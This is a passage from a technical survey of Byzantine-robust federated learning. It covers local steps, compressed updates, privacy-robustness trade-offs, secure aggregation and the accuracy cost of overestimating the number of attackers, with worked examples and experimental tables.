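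Smaller steps can prevent most of this drift. Allouah and colleagues let each client take K local steps with a learning rate proportional to 1/K, so that it travels about as far in total as it would in one ordinary step. The noise in the K gradients partly cancels, and the proved error floor is of the order of

κ(σ²/K + G²)

With the introduction's values of σ² = 9 and G² = 8.7, ten local steps reduce the expression in brackets from 17.7 to 9.6. More steps cannot bring it below 8.7, because they don't affect heterogeneity. Local steps thus partly replace momentum for clients that take part too rarely to use it. An earlier bound by Data and Diggavi grew in proportion to K and left an error floor even without attackers.

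However, the smaller learning rate reduces the communication savings. Ten local steps at a tenth of the rate move the model about as far as one full step, so they save communication rounds only to the extent that gradient noise was slowing training.

Allouah and colleagues varied K, the number of local steps, from 5 to 35 and found that accuracy under the stronger attacks rose with K. They plot these results but don't list the values. They divided CIFAR10 uniformly among clients, so only the FEMNIST runs tested clients with different data. Those runs sampled only 26 clients from a population that was one-fifth Byzantine, although the formula requires 57. No run kept the learning rate fixed while K increased, so the experiment supports using many small steps but does not measure how much harm drift can do.

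### Compressed updates

Clients can also reduce communication by sending only part of each update. In random sparsification, a client picks k of the model's d parameters at random, sends their gradient values multiplied by d/k, and sets the rest to zero. The result equals the original gradient on average, but its variance can be as high as (d/k − 1) times the squared length of the gradient. If clients send a tenth of the values, that factor is 9.

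This noise makes identical clients look different. Suppose two clients both have the gradient (1, 1) and each sends only one value, doubled. One may send (2, 0) and the other (0, 2). An average over many clients would still come close to (1, 1), but under a robust rule the difference counts as disagreement, and attackers can use it to conceal malicious updates. The coordinate-wise median fails even without attackers. If each client sends a tenth of its values, about nine in ten clients report zero for any given parameter, so the median is almost always zero and the model hardly changes.

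Gupta, Honsell and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning*, addressed the problem with a method called RoSDHB, which they presented at the AISTATS conference in 2026:

1. The server chooses k parameters at random, and every client sends its gradient values for those same parameters.
2. The server multiplies the values by d/k and sets the other parameters to zero.
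3. It keeps a separate running average of the results for each client.
4. It applies a robust rule to the running averages.

When all clients send the same subset of parameters, clients with equal gradients send equal messages. The running averages then fill in the parameters missing from any one round. Momentum works on the server here because the server applies it to each client separately, before aggregation.

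For non-convex losses, the average squared gradient after T rounds is at most of the order of

(d/k)/((1 − κB²)T) + κG²/(1 − κB²)

The error floor is the same as without compression, up to a constant. When clients send a tenth of the values, the first term takes ten times as many rounds to shrink, so in the worst case the total data sent does not fall. Gupta and colleagues also note that compression and attackers amplify each other's effects when B² is above zero, because 1 − κB² divides the compression term. Their theorem requires κB² to be at most 1/7, which limits this amplification to a factor of 7/6.

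The experiments compared RoSDHB with Byz-DASHA-PAGE, the leading earlier method, which applies variance reduction on the clients before compression. There were ten honest clients and either one or three Byzantine clients, which attacked using inner-product manipulation. The server aggregated with the trimmed mean. The table gives approximate final accuracies in percent.

| Test | RoSDHB | Byz-DASHA-PAGE |
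|---|---|---|
| MNIST, a tenth of the values or fewer | over 92.5 | 88.5 |
| CIFAR10 | over 70 | 44 |
| MNIST, a tenth of the values, very different data | 93.7 | 71.9 |

RoSDHB needed more rounds when clients sent fewer values, and the increase was larger when there were more attackers. In some tests, the smaller messages fully made up for the extra rounds. These results are better than the theory suggests, since Byz-DASHA-PAGE has a smaller proven penalty for compression than RoSDHB when a federation has many clients and few attackers.

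RoSDHB does not suit very large federations. The server has to store a running average for every client, which takes 44 GB for 1,000 clients and a model with 11 million four-byte parameters. The method also requires every client to participate in every round, and the proof does not cover batches or multiple local steps.

### The privacy trilemma

Gradients can reveal the data used to compute them, so clients may also want protection from a server that follows the protocol but tries to infer their data. Under local differential privacy, each client adds random noise to its messages so that the server can determine very little about whether any particular example was in the client's data. Changing one example can alter the probability of any set of messages by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy.

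The noise can be much larger than the gradient. If no gradient is longer than C and each client has s examples, a standard choice is to add normally distributed noise to every parameter, with a standard deviation of

σ_DP = 2C · √(2T · ln(1/δ))/(sε)

For C = 1, 1,000 examples, 500 rounds, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise added to each parameter has a standard deviation of 0.21. With a million parameters, the noise vector is about 215 units long, while the gradient is at most one unit long. An attacker can therefore send a much larger forged update without standing out. *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency* (2023) cites earlier work in which tiny coalitions could fully subvert locally private protocols.

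Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, proved how much accuracy a federation must lose to have both protections. For a simple quadratic loss, the excess training loss is at least of the order of

d/(ε²ns²) + (f/n) · 1/(ε²s²) + (f/n) · G²

up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the cost of privacy alone, and averaging over more clients reduces it. The last is the cost of robustness alone, as in the earlier lower bounds. The middle term appears only when the federation needs both, because attackers can exploit the privacy noise. If the share of attackers stays the same, adding clients does not reduce it.

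The middle term is f/d times the first, so it is small for a large model. With ten attackers and a million parameters, it is a hundred-thousandth of the error from privacy alone. This holds only for a suitable aggregation rule, such as SMEA, which Allouah and colleagues designed for this setting. SMEA measures variance in one direction at a time, and privacy noise is modest in any single direction because it spreads over all of them. With the coordinate-wise or geometric median, the middle term in the proved bound is d times larger, which in this example is ten times the error from privacy alone.

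SMEA with worker momentum reaches the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor for strongly convex losses. Momentum can remove ordinary gradient noise but not the privacy terms. Every extra round reveals more about the clients' data, so the variance of the privacy noise has to grow in proportion to the number of rounds T, which cancels the benefit of averaging over more rounds.

SMEA is impractical for large federations because it must examine every possible group of n − f clients. The lower-bound theorem applies only when ε is small. With 100 clients and 1,000 examples each, ε must be below about 0.007, which is extremely strong privacy. Allouah and colleagues note that a different proof would remove this condition but give a slightly weaker bound.

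Privacy and robustness conflict only when clients don't trust the server with their exact updates. If they do trust it and only the finished model needs protection, earlier researchers found that privacy and robustness help each other, because the server can filter the exact updates before adding noise.

### Privacy noise and the generalisation error

The trilemma concerns the training loss. In *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (July 2026), Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues asked whether it also applies to the generalisation error. They found that as more noise is added, this error first rises and then falls.

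Their analysis again measures how much one changed example can alter the model's loss. For convex losses with learning rate η, this instability after T rounds is at most of the order of

ηC²T · (1/((n − f)s) + √κ + √κ · (σ_DP/C) · √(1 + d/(n − f)))

The first two terms are the same as without privacy. The third grows in proportion to the noise and disappears when f = 0, since κ can then be zero. Boudou and colleagues proved that the order of this third term cannot be improved for SMEA when privacy is weak and more than a minimum share of clients are Byzantine.

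The proof builds on the reactive attackers that Boudou and colleagues had used to show that forged updates can harm generalisation more than poisoned data. Byzantine clients check the honest messages for signs of one particular example and choose their own messages based on whether it seems to be present. When the privacy noise is weak, they can usually detect the example, and the noise lets them send a more harmful update that SMEA will still accept. When the noise is strong, they can't detect the example, so they can't adapt their messages to it.

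Differential privacy itself guarantees the eventual decrease in instability. If the loss never exceeds a limit M, the instability of any private method is at most M(e^ε − 1 + δ), whatever the attackers do. This bound is about 0.11M at ε = 0.1, but above ε of about 0.69 it exceeds M and is uninformative. The guarantee is therefore useful only under strong privacy. Boudou and colleagues acknowledge that practical systems usually use weaker settings, where noise and attackers make each other's effects worse.

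A model with a small generalisation error can still be inaccurate. A model that is almost entirely noise performs about equally badly on training data and new data, so its generalisation error is close to zero. The total error on new data also includes the training error, and the trilemma still applies to that part. The 2026 result rules out one possible drawback of strong privacy but does not show that a private and robust federation can train a good model.

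Boudou and colleagues tested the prediction with seven clients, usually including one attacker, and 200 examples per honest client. They varied the noise by a factor of 256, which corresponds to ε falling from about 27 to 0.1 if δ is 0.00001. With logistic regression on synthetic data and MNIST, the generalisation error rose and then fell as predicted. The error was considerably higher with three attackers than with one or two. A neural network on CIFAR10, which the theory does not cover, showed a similar but less clear pattern. Results varied greatly between runs, so the pattern describes averages over many runs. They used few clients because SMEA becomes too slow with more.

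### Secure aggregation

Clients can avoid most of this noise by using secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of their updates. The sum is enough for plain averaging, but Krum, the median and the trimmed mean need the individual updates. In the six-client example with the forged update (−45, −45), the server would see only the sum, (−30, −30). Six honest clients that each sent (−5, −5) would produce the same sum, so the server could not detect the forged update or remove it.

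Aggregation rules that start by averaging groups of clients, such as the geometric median of means or bucketing, could retain some privacy. The server needs only the sum of each group's updates, so clients could run secure aggregation within their groups. Larger groups hide each client better, but one attacker then spoils a larger number of honest updates.

Boudou and colleagues had already proposed cryptographic limits on what clients can send. They also suggest that honest clients share a random seed and use it to coordinate their noise. This improves the guarantees for the training loss but weakens the privacy guarantee, which protects a client only as long as the clients that share its seed keep the seed secret from the server.

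## Accuracy lost when nobody attacks, 2025–2026

A server that samples clients has to prepare for more attackers than it meets in a typical round. An operator who doesn't know f has a similar reason to set f̂ high. Experimenters have measured the accuracy lost to this caution since Krum was introduced, but theorists usually assumed that f̂ = f. In 2025, two groups worked out what happens when the two differ, including when every client is honest.

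### Ten honest clients

Suppose again that three of ten clients report 1 and seven report 0. This time all ten are honest, so the correct average is 0.3. A rule built to tolerate three attackers must still return 0, because the three 1s could come from attackers. The rule's squared error is 0.09, and the variance of the ten reports is 0.21. Its robustness coefficient κ is therefore at least 0.09/0.21 = 3/7, even though nobody attacks.

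The same calculation works for any numbers. If f̂ clients report 1 and the other n − f̂ report 0, the mean is f̂/n and the variance is f̂(n − f̂)/n². Dividing the squared mean by the variance gives the bound that Yang and colleagues proved in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*:

κ ≥ f̂/(n − f̂) when f = 0

When the operator prepares for a small minority of attackers, the minimum κ is only slightly lower if none are present. With 100 clients and f̂ = 10, it is 0.111 if every client is honest and 0.125 if ten are Byzantine. The gap is much larger when the operator prepares for a large minority. With f̂ = 40, the minimum is 0.67 if every client is honest and 2 if 40 are Byzantine.

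The trimmed mean attains the no-attack bound, so no other rule with the same f̂ has a smaller worst-case error when all clients are honest. With 20 clients and f̂ = 4, its no-attack κ is 0.25. *Fixing by Mixing* gives an upper bound of 2.67 for the same rule, which is larger because it also covers the case of four attackers and is not exact.

The trimmed mean makes its largest error only when the reports are lopsided. Deep Paper, an unsigned web summary of Yang and colleagues' work, describes the worst case as f̂ clients at one extreme and the rest at the other. If five of ten clients report 1 and five report 0, the trimmed mean with f̂ = 3 returns 0.5, the exact mean, even though the variance is 0.25, compared with 0.21 when three report 1 and seven report 0. Rare data tend to produce lopsided reports. If three of ten hospitals treat a certain disease, those three send large gradients for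 the parameters that matter only for that disease, and the other seven send gradients near zero.

Trimming less reduces the error in such cases. For three 1s and seven 0s, the trimmed mean returns 0.25 with f̂ = 1, 0.17 with f̂ = 2 and 0 with f̂ = 3.

### The error floor with honest clients

More training rounds do not remove this error. With the ten clients' losses used in the earlier lower bound and μ = 1, the rule returns the seven clients' common gradient in every round, so training ends at w = 0. The best model for all ten clients is w = 0.3, and the average loss at w = 0 is 0.045 above its minimum.

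Yang and colleagues proved that the excess loss after long training can be as high as

f̂/(n − f̂) · G²/(2μ)

for losses that satisfy a condition slightly weaker than strong convexity. In the example, G² is 0.21, so the formula gives 3/7 × 0.21/2 = 0.045. For the trimmed mean with a suitable learning rate, the same expression is also an upper bound, so the worst case is known exactly. For non-convex losses, the average squared gradient can stay as high as f̂/(n − f̂) · G².

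These results apply to gradient descent in which clients use all their data and B² = 0. The floor then disappears when G² = 0, because the clients send identical gradients and every robust rule returns that same gradient. Yang and colleagues conclude that when the clients' data differ, tolerating more Byzantine clients inevitably worsens worst-case performance without an attack.

### Setting f̂ too high

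Chen and colleagues extended the analysis in October 2025 to every combination of f̂ and f. They also allowed clients to take several local steps, as in federated averaging.

Their argument for overestimates uses the same ten reports. Suppose f̂ is still 3, but one of the clients that reported 0 is Byzantine. The rule must return 0 as before. The nine honest clients reported three 1s and six 0s, so their mean is 1/3 and their variance is 2/9. The squared error is 1/9, or half the variance. In general, for any f up to f̂,

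κ ≥ f̂/(n − f − f̂)

Setting f = f̂ gives the bound from *Fixing by Mixing*, and setting f = 0 gives Yang and colleagues' bound. (A remark in Chen and colleagues' paper misprints the denominator for f = 0 as n − 2f̂.) The table gives the smallest possible κ for 20 clients.

| Byzantine clients present | f̂ = 1 | f̂ = 4 | f̂ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| f = 1 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
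| f = 4 | no general guarantee | 0.33 | 1.29 |
| f = 9 | no general guarantee | no general guarantee | 4.50 |

If an operator sets f̂ = 9 and only one client attacks, the minimum κ is about 16 times as high as with f̂ = 1. Client sampling makes some of this increase unavoidable. In the earlier example, the server sampled 26 clients and set f̂ = 11, although the average round contained 2.6 attackers. In a round with three attackers, the minimum κ is 0.92, compared with 0.15 for f̂ = 3.

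Chen and colleagues then showed that the error persists through training. In their construction, f̂ honest clients have their best model at w = −1, while all the others have theirs at w = 0. The Byzantine clients behave exactly like honest members of the larger group. Because n − f̂ clients send identical updates, the rule must return that update, and the model can only settle at w = 0. The average squared gradient there is

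f̂/(n − f − f̂) · G²

and the excess loss is this amount divided by 2μ. The result holds for any number of local steps and any constant learning rate, apart from cases in which the model never leaves its starting point. The attackers in this proof forge nothing. The server makes the error by itself, because it has promised to withstand f̂ attackers.

To prove the matching upper bound, Chen and colleagues first showed that a rule with coefficient κ for f̂ attackers keeps that coefficient when the actual number of attackers, f, is smaller. Any set of n − f honest clients contains many smaller sets of n − f̂ clients. The guarantee holds for each smaller set, and averaging over all of them gives the guarantee for the whole set.

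Because this argument does not show how small κ can be, Chen and colleagues analysed nearest-neighbour mixing followed by Krum and proved that its κ is at most 84f̂/(n − f − f̂). This upper bound has the same form as the lower bound but is 84 times as large. Their convergence theorem multiplies κ by another 90, so the guaranteed floor is 7,560 times the lower bound. The proofs establish how the floor grows with f̂ but give almost no information about its actual height under attack.

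Setting f̂ too high may also slow training. When κ exceeds 1/12, the main term in Chen and colleagues' bound that shrinks as the number of rounds T grows is, up to constants, √κ · L · (initial loss − minimum loss)/T^(2/3). Quadrupling κ therefore means about 2.8 times as many rounds to reduce this term to the same level. Chen and colleagues don't prove a matching lower bound for the speed, so a better analysis might remove the slowdown from the bound.

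### Setting f̂ too low

Suppose seven honest clients report 0 and three Byzantine clients report 1, but the operator has set f̂ to 2. The trimmed mean removes two 0s and two 1s, then averages the remaining five 0s and one 1 to get 1/6. The honest clients agree exactly, so the allowed error is 0 for every finite κ. If the attackers send 6,000 instead of 1, the trimmed mean is 1,000.

Attackers can use the surviving value to push the model in any direction. For example, if the seven honest clients have the loss w²/2, each reports the gradient w. If the three attackers send −(5w + 6), the trimmed mean keeps five honest values and one forged one, and returns (5w − 5w − 6)/6 = −1. Starting from w = 0, the model then moves away from its best value by the learning rate in every round, and the loss grows without limit. Chen and colleagues proved that divergence is possible for any f̂ below f, from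 any starting point and at any constant learning rate.

By their theorem, some, but not necessarily all, rules built for f̂ attackers fail against more. Krum with f̂ = 2 would return the honest update in this example, because each of the seven honest clients has six identical neighbours. The coordinate-wise median would also return it. The trimmed mean does not tolerate more than f̂ attackers in this way.

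### Rules without an f̂ to set

The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median have the same problem, even though the operator does not set f̂ for them. The lower bound depends on how many attackers a rule can withstand. Both medians can withstand any minority, so with 20 clients the bound for f̂ = 9 applies to them.

Chen and colleagues list Yang and colleagues' no-attack values of κ for the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean. With 20 clients, the median has a κ of 9/11, or about 0.82. The trimmed mean with f̂ = 9 has the same κ, because both rules then average the middle two values.

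For the geometric median, κ is 1 and can't be larger. The distance from the mean to the geometric median is at most the reports' average distance to the geometric median. The geometric median minimizes this average, so it is at most the reports' average distance to the mean, which never exceeds the standard deviation. Squaring gives κ ≤ 1. This improves on the older bound, which gives 4 for f = 0, but κ stays at 1 even when the operator expects almost no attackers.

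Estimating f from the current updates does not help either. A rule that can withstand three attackers among ten clients must return 0 whenever seven clients report 0, even if it estimates f first. Even the method of Parsa and colleagues, which learns its weights, assigns them to a fixed number of clients, so someone still has to decide how many to leave out.

The server can reduce the error in the honest case by giving up the guarantee of a finite κ. In the ten-client example, norm bounding with a threshold of 0.5 shortens each 1 to 0.5 and returns 0.15. The error is 0.15 whether all ten clients are honest or the three that reported 1 are Byzantine, and three attackers who sent 1,000 could not increase it. However, there can be some error even when all the honest clients agree, which a finite κ would rule out.

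### Measured losses

Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, on CIFAR10 with 16 clients and the trimmed mean. They varied f̂ from 0, which is plain averaging, to 7. In half the runs all clients were honest, and in the others four clients sent random numbers. As before, α is 0.1 when the clients' data are very different and 10 when they are similar. The table shows accuracy in percent.

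| f̂ | No attack, α = 0.1 | No attack, α = 10 | 4 Byzantine, α = 0.1 | 4 Byzantine, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 62.3 | 79.5 | 12.9 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 53.0 | 79.6 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 5 | 47.3 | 77.7 | 49.8 | 75.8 |
| 6 | 45.3 | 77.9 | 47.7 | 74.4 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

An unnecessary defence reduced accuracy more when clients' data differed more. With f̂ = 7 and no attackers, the model lost 22 percentage points of accuracy when the data were very different, 3.8 at an intermediate setting (α = 1), and 2.4 when the data were similar.

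The accuracy losses did not track the theoretical bound. For 16 clients, f̂/(n − f̂) rises from 0.14 at f̂ = 2 to 0.78 at f̂ = 7, so most of the predicted damage comes at high values of f̂. But when clients held very different data, more than half the fall in accuracy had already happened at f̂ = 2. The bound describes the worst possible set of updates, and it limits how small the squared gradient can get, which does not translate directly into classification errors.

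Underestimating f by one client sharply reduced accuracy. With four attackers and f̂ = 3, accuracy was 11.5% when clients' data were very different and 25.7% when they were similar, compared with 54.6% and 75.8% for f̂ = 4. The forged values were random numbers centred on zero, so for roughly one parameter in eight, all four lay on the same side of the honest values. Trimming three values from each end then left one forged value in the average.

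On very different data with f̂ = 4, the model was more accurate with four attackers (54.6%) than with none (48.5%), probably because the attackers' random values were so extreme that the rule trimmed them first. For each parameter, it would then have discarded only about four of the 12 honest values, compared with eight of 16 when everyone was honest. The result also shows that the attack was weak. Attackers who kept their updates within the honest spread could have done more damage at f̂ = 4 and above, so the last two columns probably understate the loss under a skilled attack.

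Yang and colleagues also trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR10 without attackers. According to Deep Paper, averaging reached about 89% accuracy. With α = 0.1 and f̂ = 7, Multi-Krum reached about 40% and the trimmed mean about 10%, which is no better than guessing. These figures are second-hand and rounded. Deep Paper doesn't give the number of clients, but f̂ = 7 would be below half only with at least 15.

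The trimmed mean did much worse there than the 43% that Chen and colleagues measured at the same α and f̂. The results are not directly comparable, because Chen and colleagues' clients took 49 local steps per round on very different data, while Yang and colleagues studied training with one gradient step per round. Averaging was also much less accurate in Chen and colleagues' test.

Yang and colleagues then added nearest-neighbour mixing before the trimmed mean. Deep Paper reports accuracy of up to about 86% when clients held very different data and the mixing step was set to tolerate one Byzantine client. That setting recovered nearly all the lost accuracy but gave up much of the protection.

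In the ten-client example, a mixing step set for one attacker replaces each update with the average of its nine nearest updates. The seven 0s become 2/9 and the three 1s become 1/3, so the trimmed mean with f̂ = 3 returns 0.22, much closer to the correct 0.3 than the 0 it returns without mixing. But if the three unusual clients are Byzantine and send 1,000, mixing spreads their values to every update and the trimmed mean returns 222. Setting f̂ = 3 in the trimmed mean doesn't prevent this, because all ten of its inputs are already corrupt.

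### Choosing f̂

In their work on bucketing, Karimireddy and colleagues suggest treating the tolerated share of attackers as a measure of how hard an attack is, since an attacker has to control more than that share of clients to succeed. They recommend that developers who claim robustness state the share. They write that tolerating a share near one half makes training conservative and slow, while tolerating 5% to 10% has almost no effect on convergence.

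Chen and colleagues' measurements support this advice only when clients hold similar data. With the trimmed mean, preparing for one attacker among 16 clients (6%) lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points at α = 10, where clients' data are similar, but by 3.3 points at α = 0.1, where they differ more. Preparing for two attackers (12.5%) lowered it by 12.6 points at α = 0.1. Karimireddy and colleagues, however, preferred centered clipping, which lost almost no accuracy in their own tests without attackers.

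The same measurements can be used to estimate roughly when a defence is worthwhile. Suppose the operator must choose between f̂ = 0 and f̂ = 4, and either nobody attacks or four clients send random values. When clients have similar data, the defence lowers accuracy by 2.3 points without an attack and raises it by 65.8 points with one, so it raises expected accuracy if the chance of an attack is above about 3%. When clients have very different data, the defence lowers accuracy by 17.1 points without an attack and raises it by 44.6 with one, so the chance has to be above about 28%.

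Averages of this kind don't account for whether an attack would be noticed. An operator would notice a model with 10% accuracy and could retrain with the defence on, so starting without one is less risky. But the operator might never notice a hidden attack that lowers accuracy by a few points. A hospital may also care more about avoiding the worst outcome than about the average.

### Switching defences during training

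An operator can also change the defence during training. Nanjing University's *ICML 2025 Accepted Papers* (2025) describes a procedure based on Yang and colleagues' experiments. The server uses a robust rule for most of the training, so that a faulty machine does not force a restart. Near convergence, if all the machines seem healthy, the server switches to plain averaging to recover the lost accuracy.

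In the ten-client example, this works quickly. The robust rule brings the model to w = 0, and averaging then moves it towards 0.3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the distance to 0.3 shrinks by a tenth each round, so 22 rounds remove 90% of it. A neural network may need much longer if the robust rule has kept it from learning whole classes. If the first phase ends at 10% accuracy, for example, nearly all the training would have to happen in the averaging phase.

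The recipe suits hardware faults, which are not timed to the server's switch to averaging. A deliberate attacker can have its clients follow the training procedure correctly until the switch, then send a single forged update that can move the model anywhere. Malinovsky and colleagues' shift-back attack relies on a similar delay. Under the Nanjing recipe, a forged update does the most damage in the last round, because no later round can correct the model.

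The server can limit this risk by keeping a copy of the model from before the switch and testing both versions at the end. A destroyed model would be obvious, but detecting a small loss of accuracy requires representative test data, and a server with such data could have used a method such as Zeno or FLTrust from the beginning. Switching to norm bounding instead of averaging would also limit how far attackers could move the model in a short final phase.

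*Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) proposes a server that chooses adaptively among existing defences, and reports that this keeps training robust even when a substantial proportion of updates are poisoned. It also introduces an attack called Trapsetter, which lowered test accuracy by 8 to 10% more than other leading attacks, and warns against treating existing defences as secure.

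A server that adjusts f̂ from past behaviour is also vulnerable to attackers who wait. If it lowers f̂ from 4 to 0 after several hundred quiet rounds, it will be using plain averaging when four waiting attackers begin. The server cannot identify them from earlier rounds, because they behaved correctly until then. Raising f̂ after the first suspicious round protects later rounds, but the forged updates have already changed the model, so the server also has to restore an earlier copy.

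Attackers might also be able to keep an adaptive f̂ high by having a few clients occasionally send obviously bad updates. The robust rule would reject every forged update, but it would also keep discarding honest ones. In Chen and colleagues' test with very different data across clients, raising f̂ from 0 to 7 reduced accuracy from 65.6% to 43.4% without any attack.
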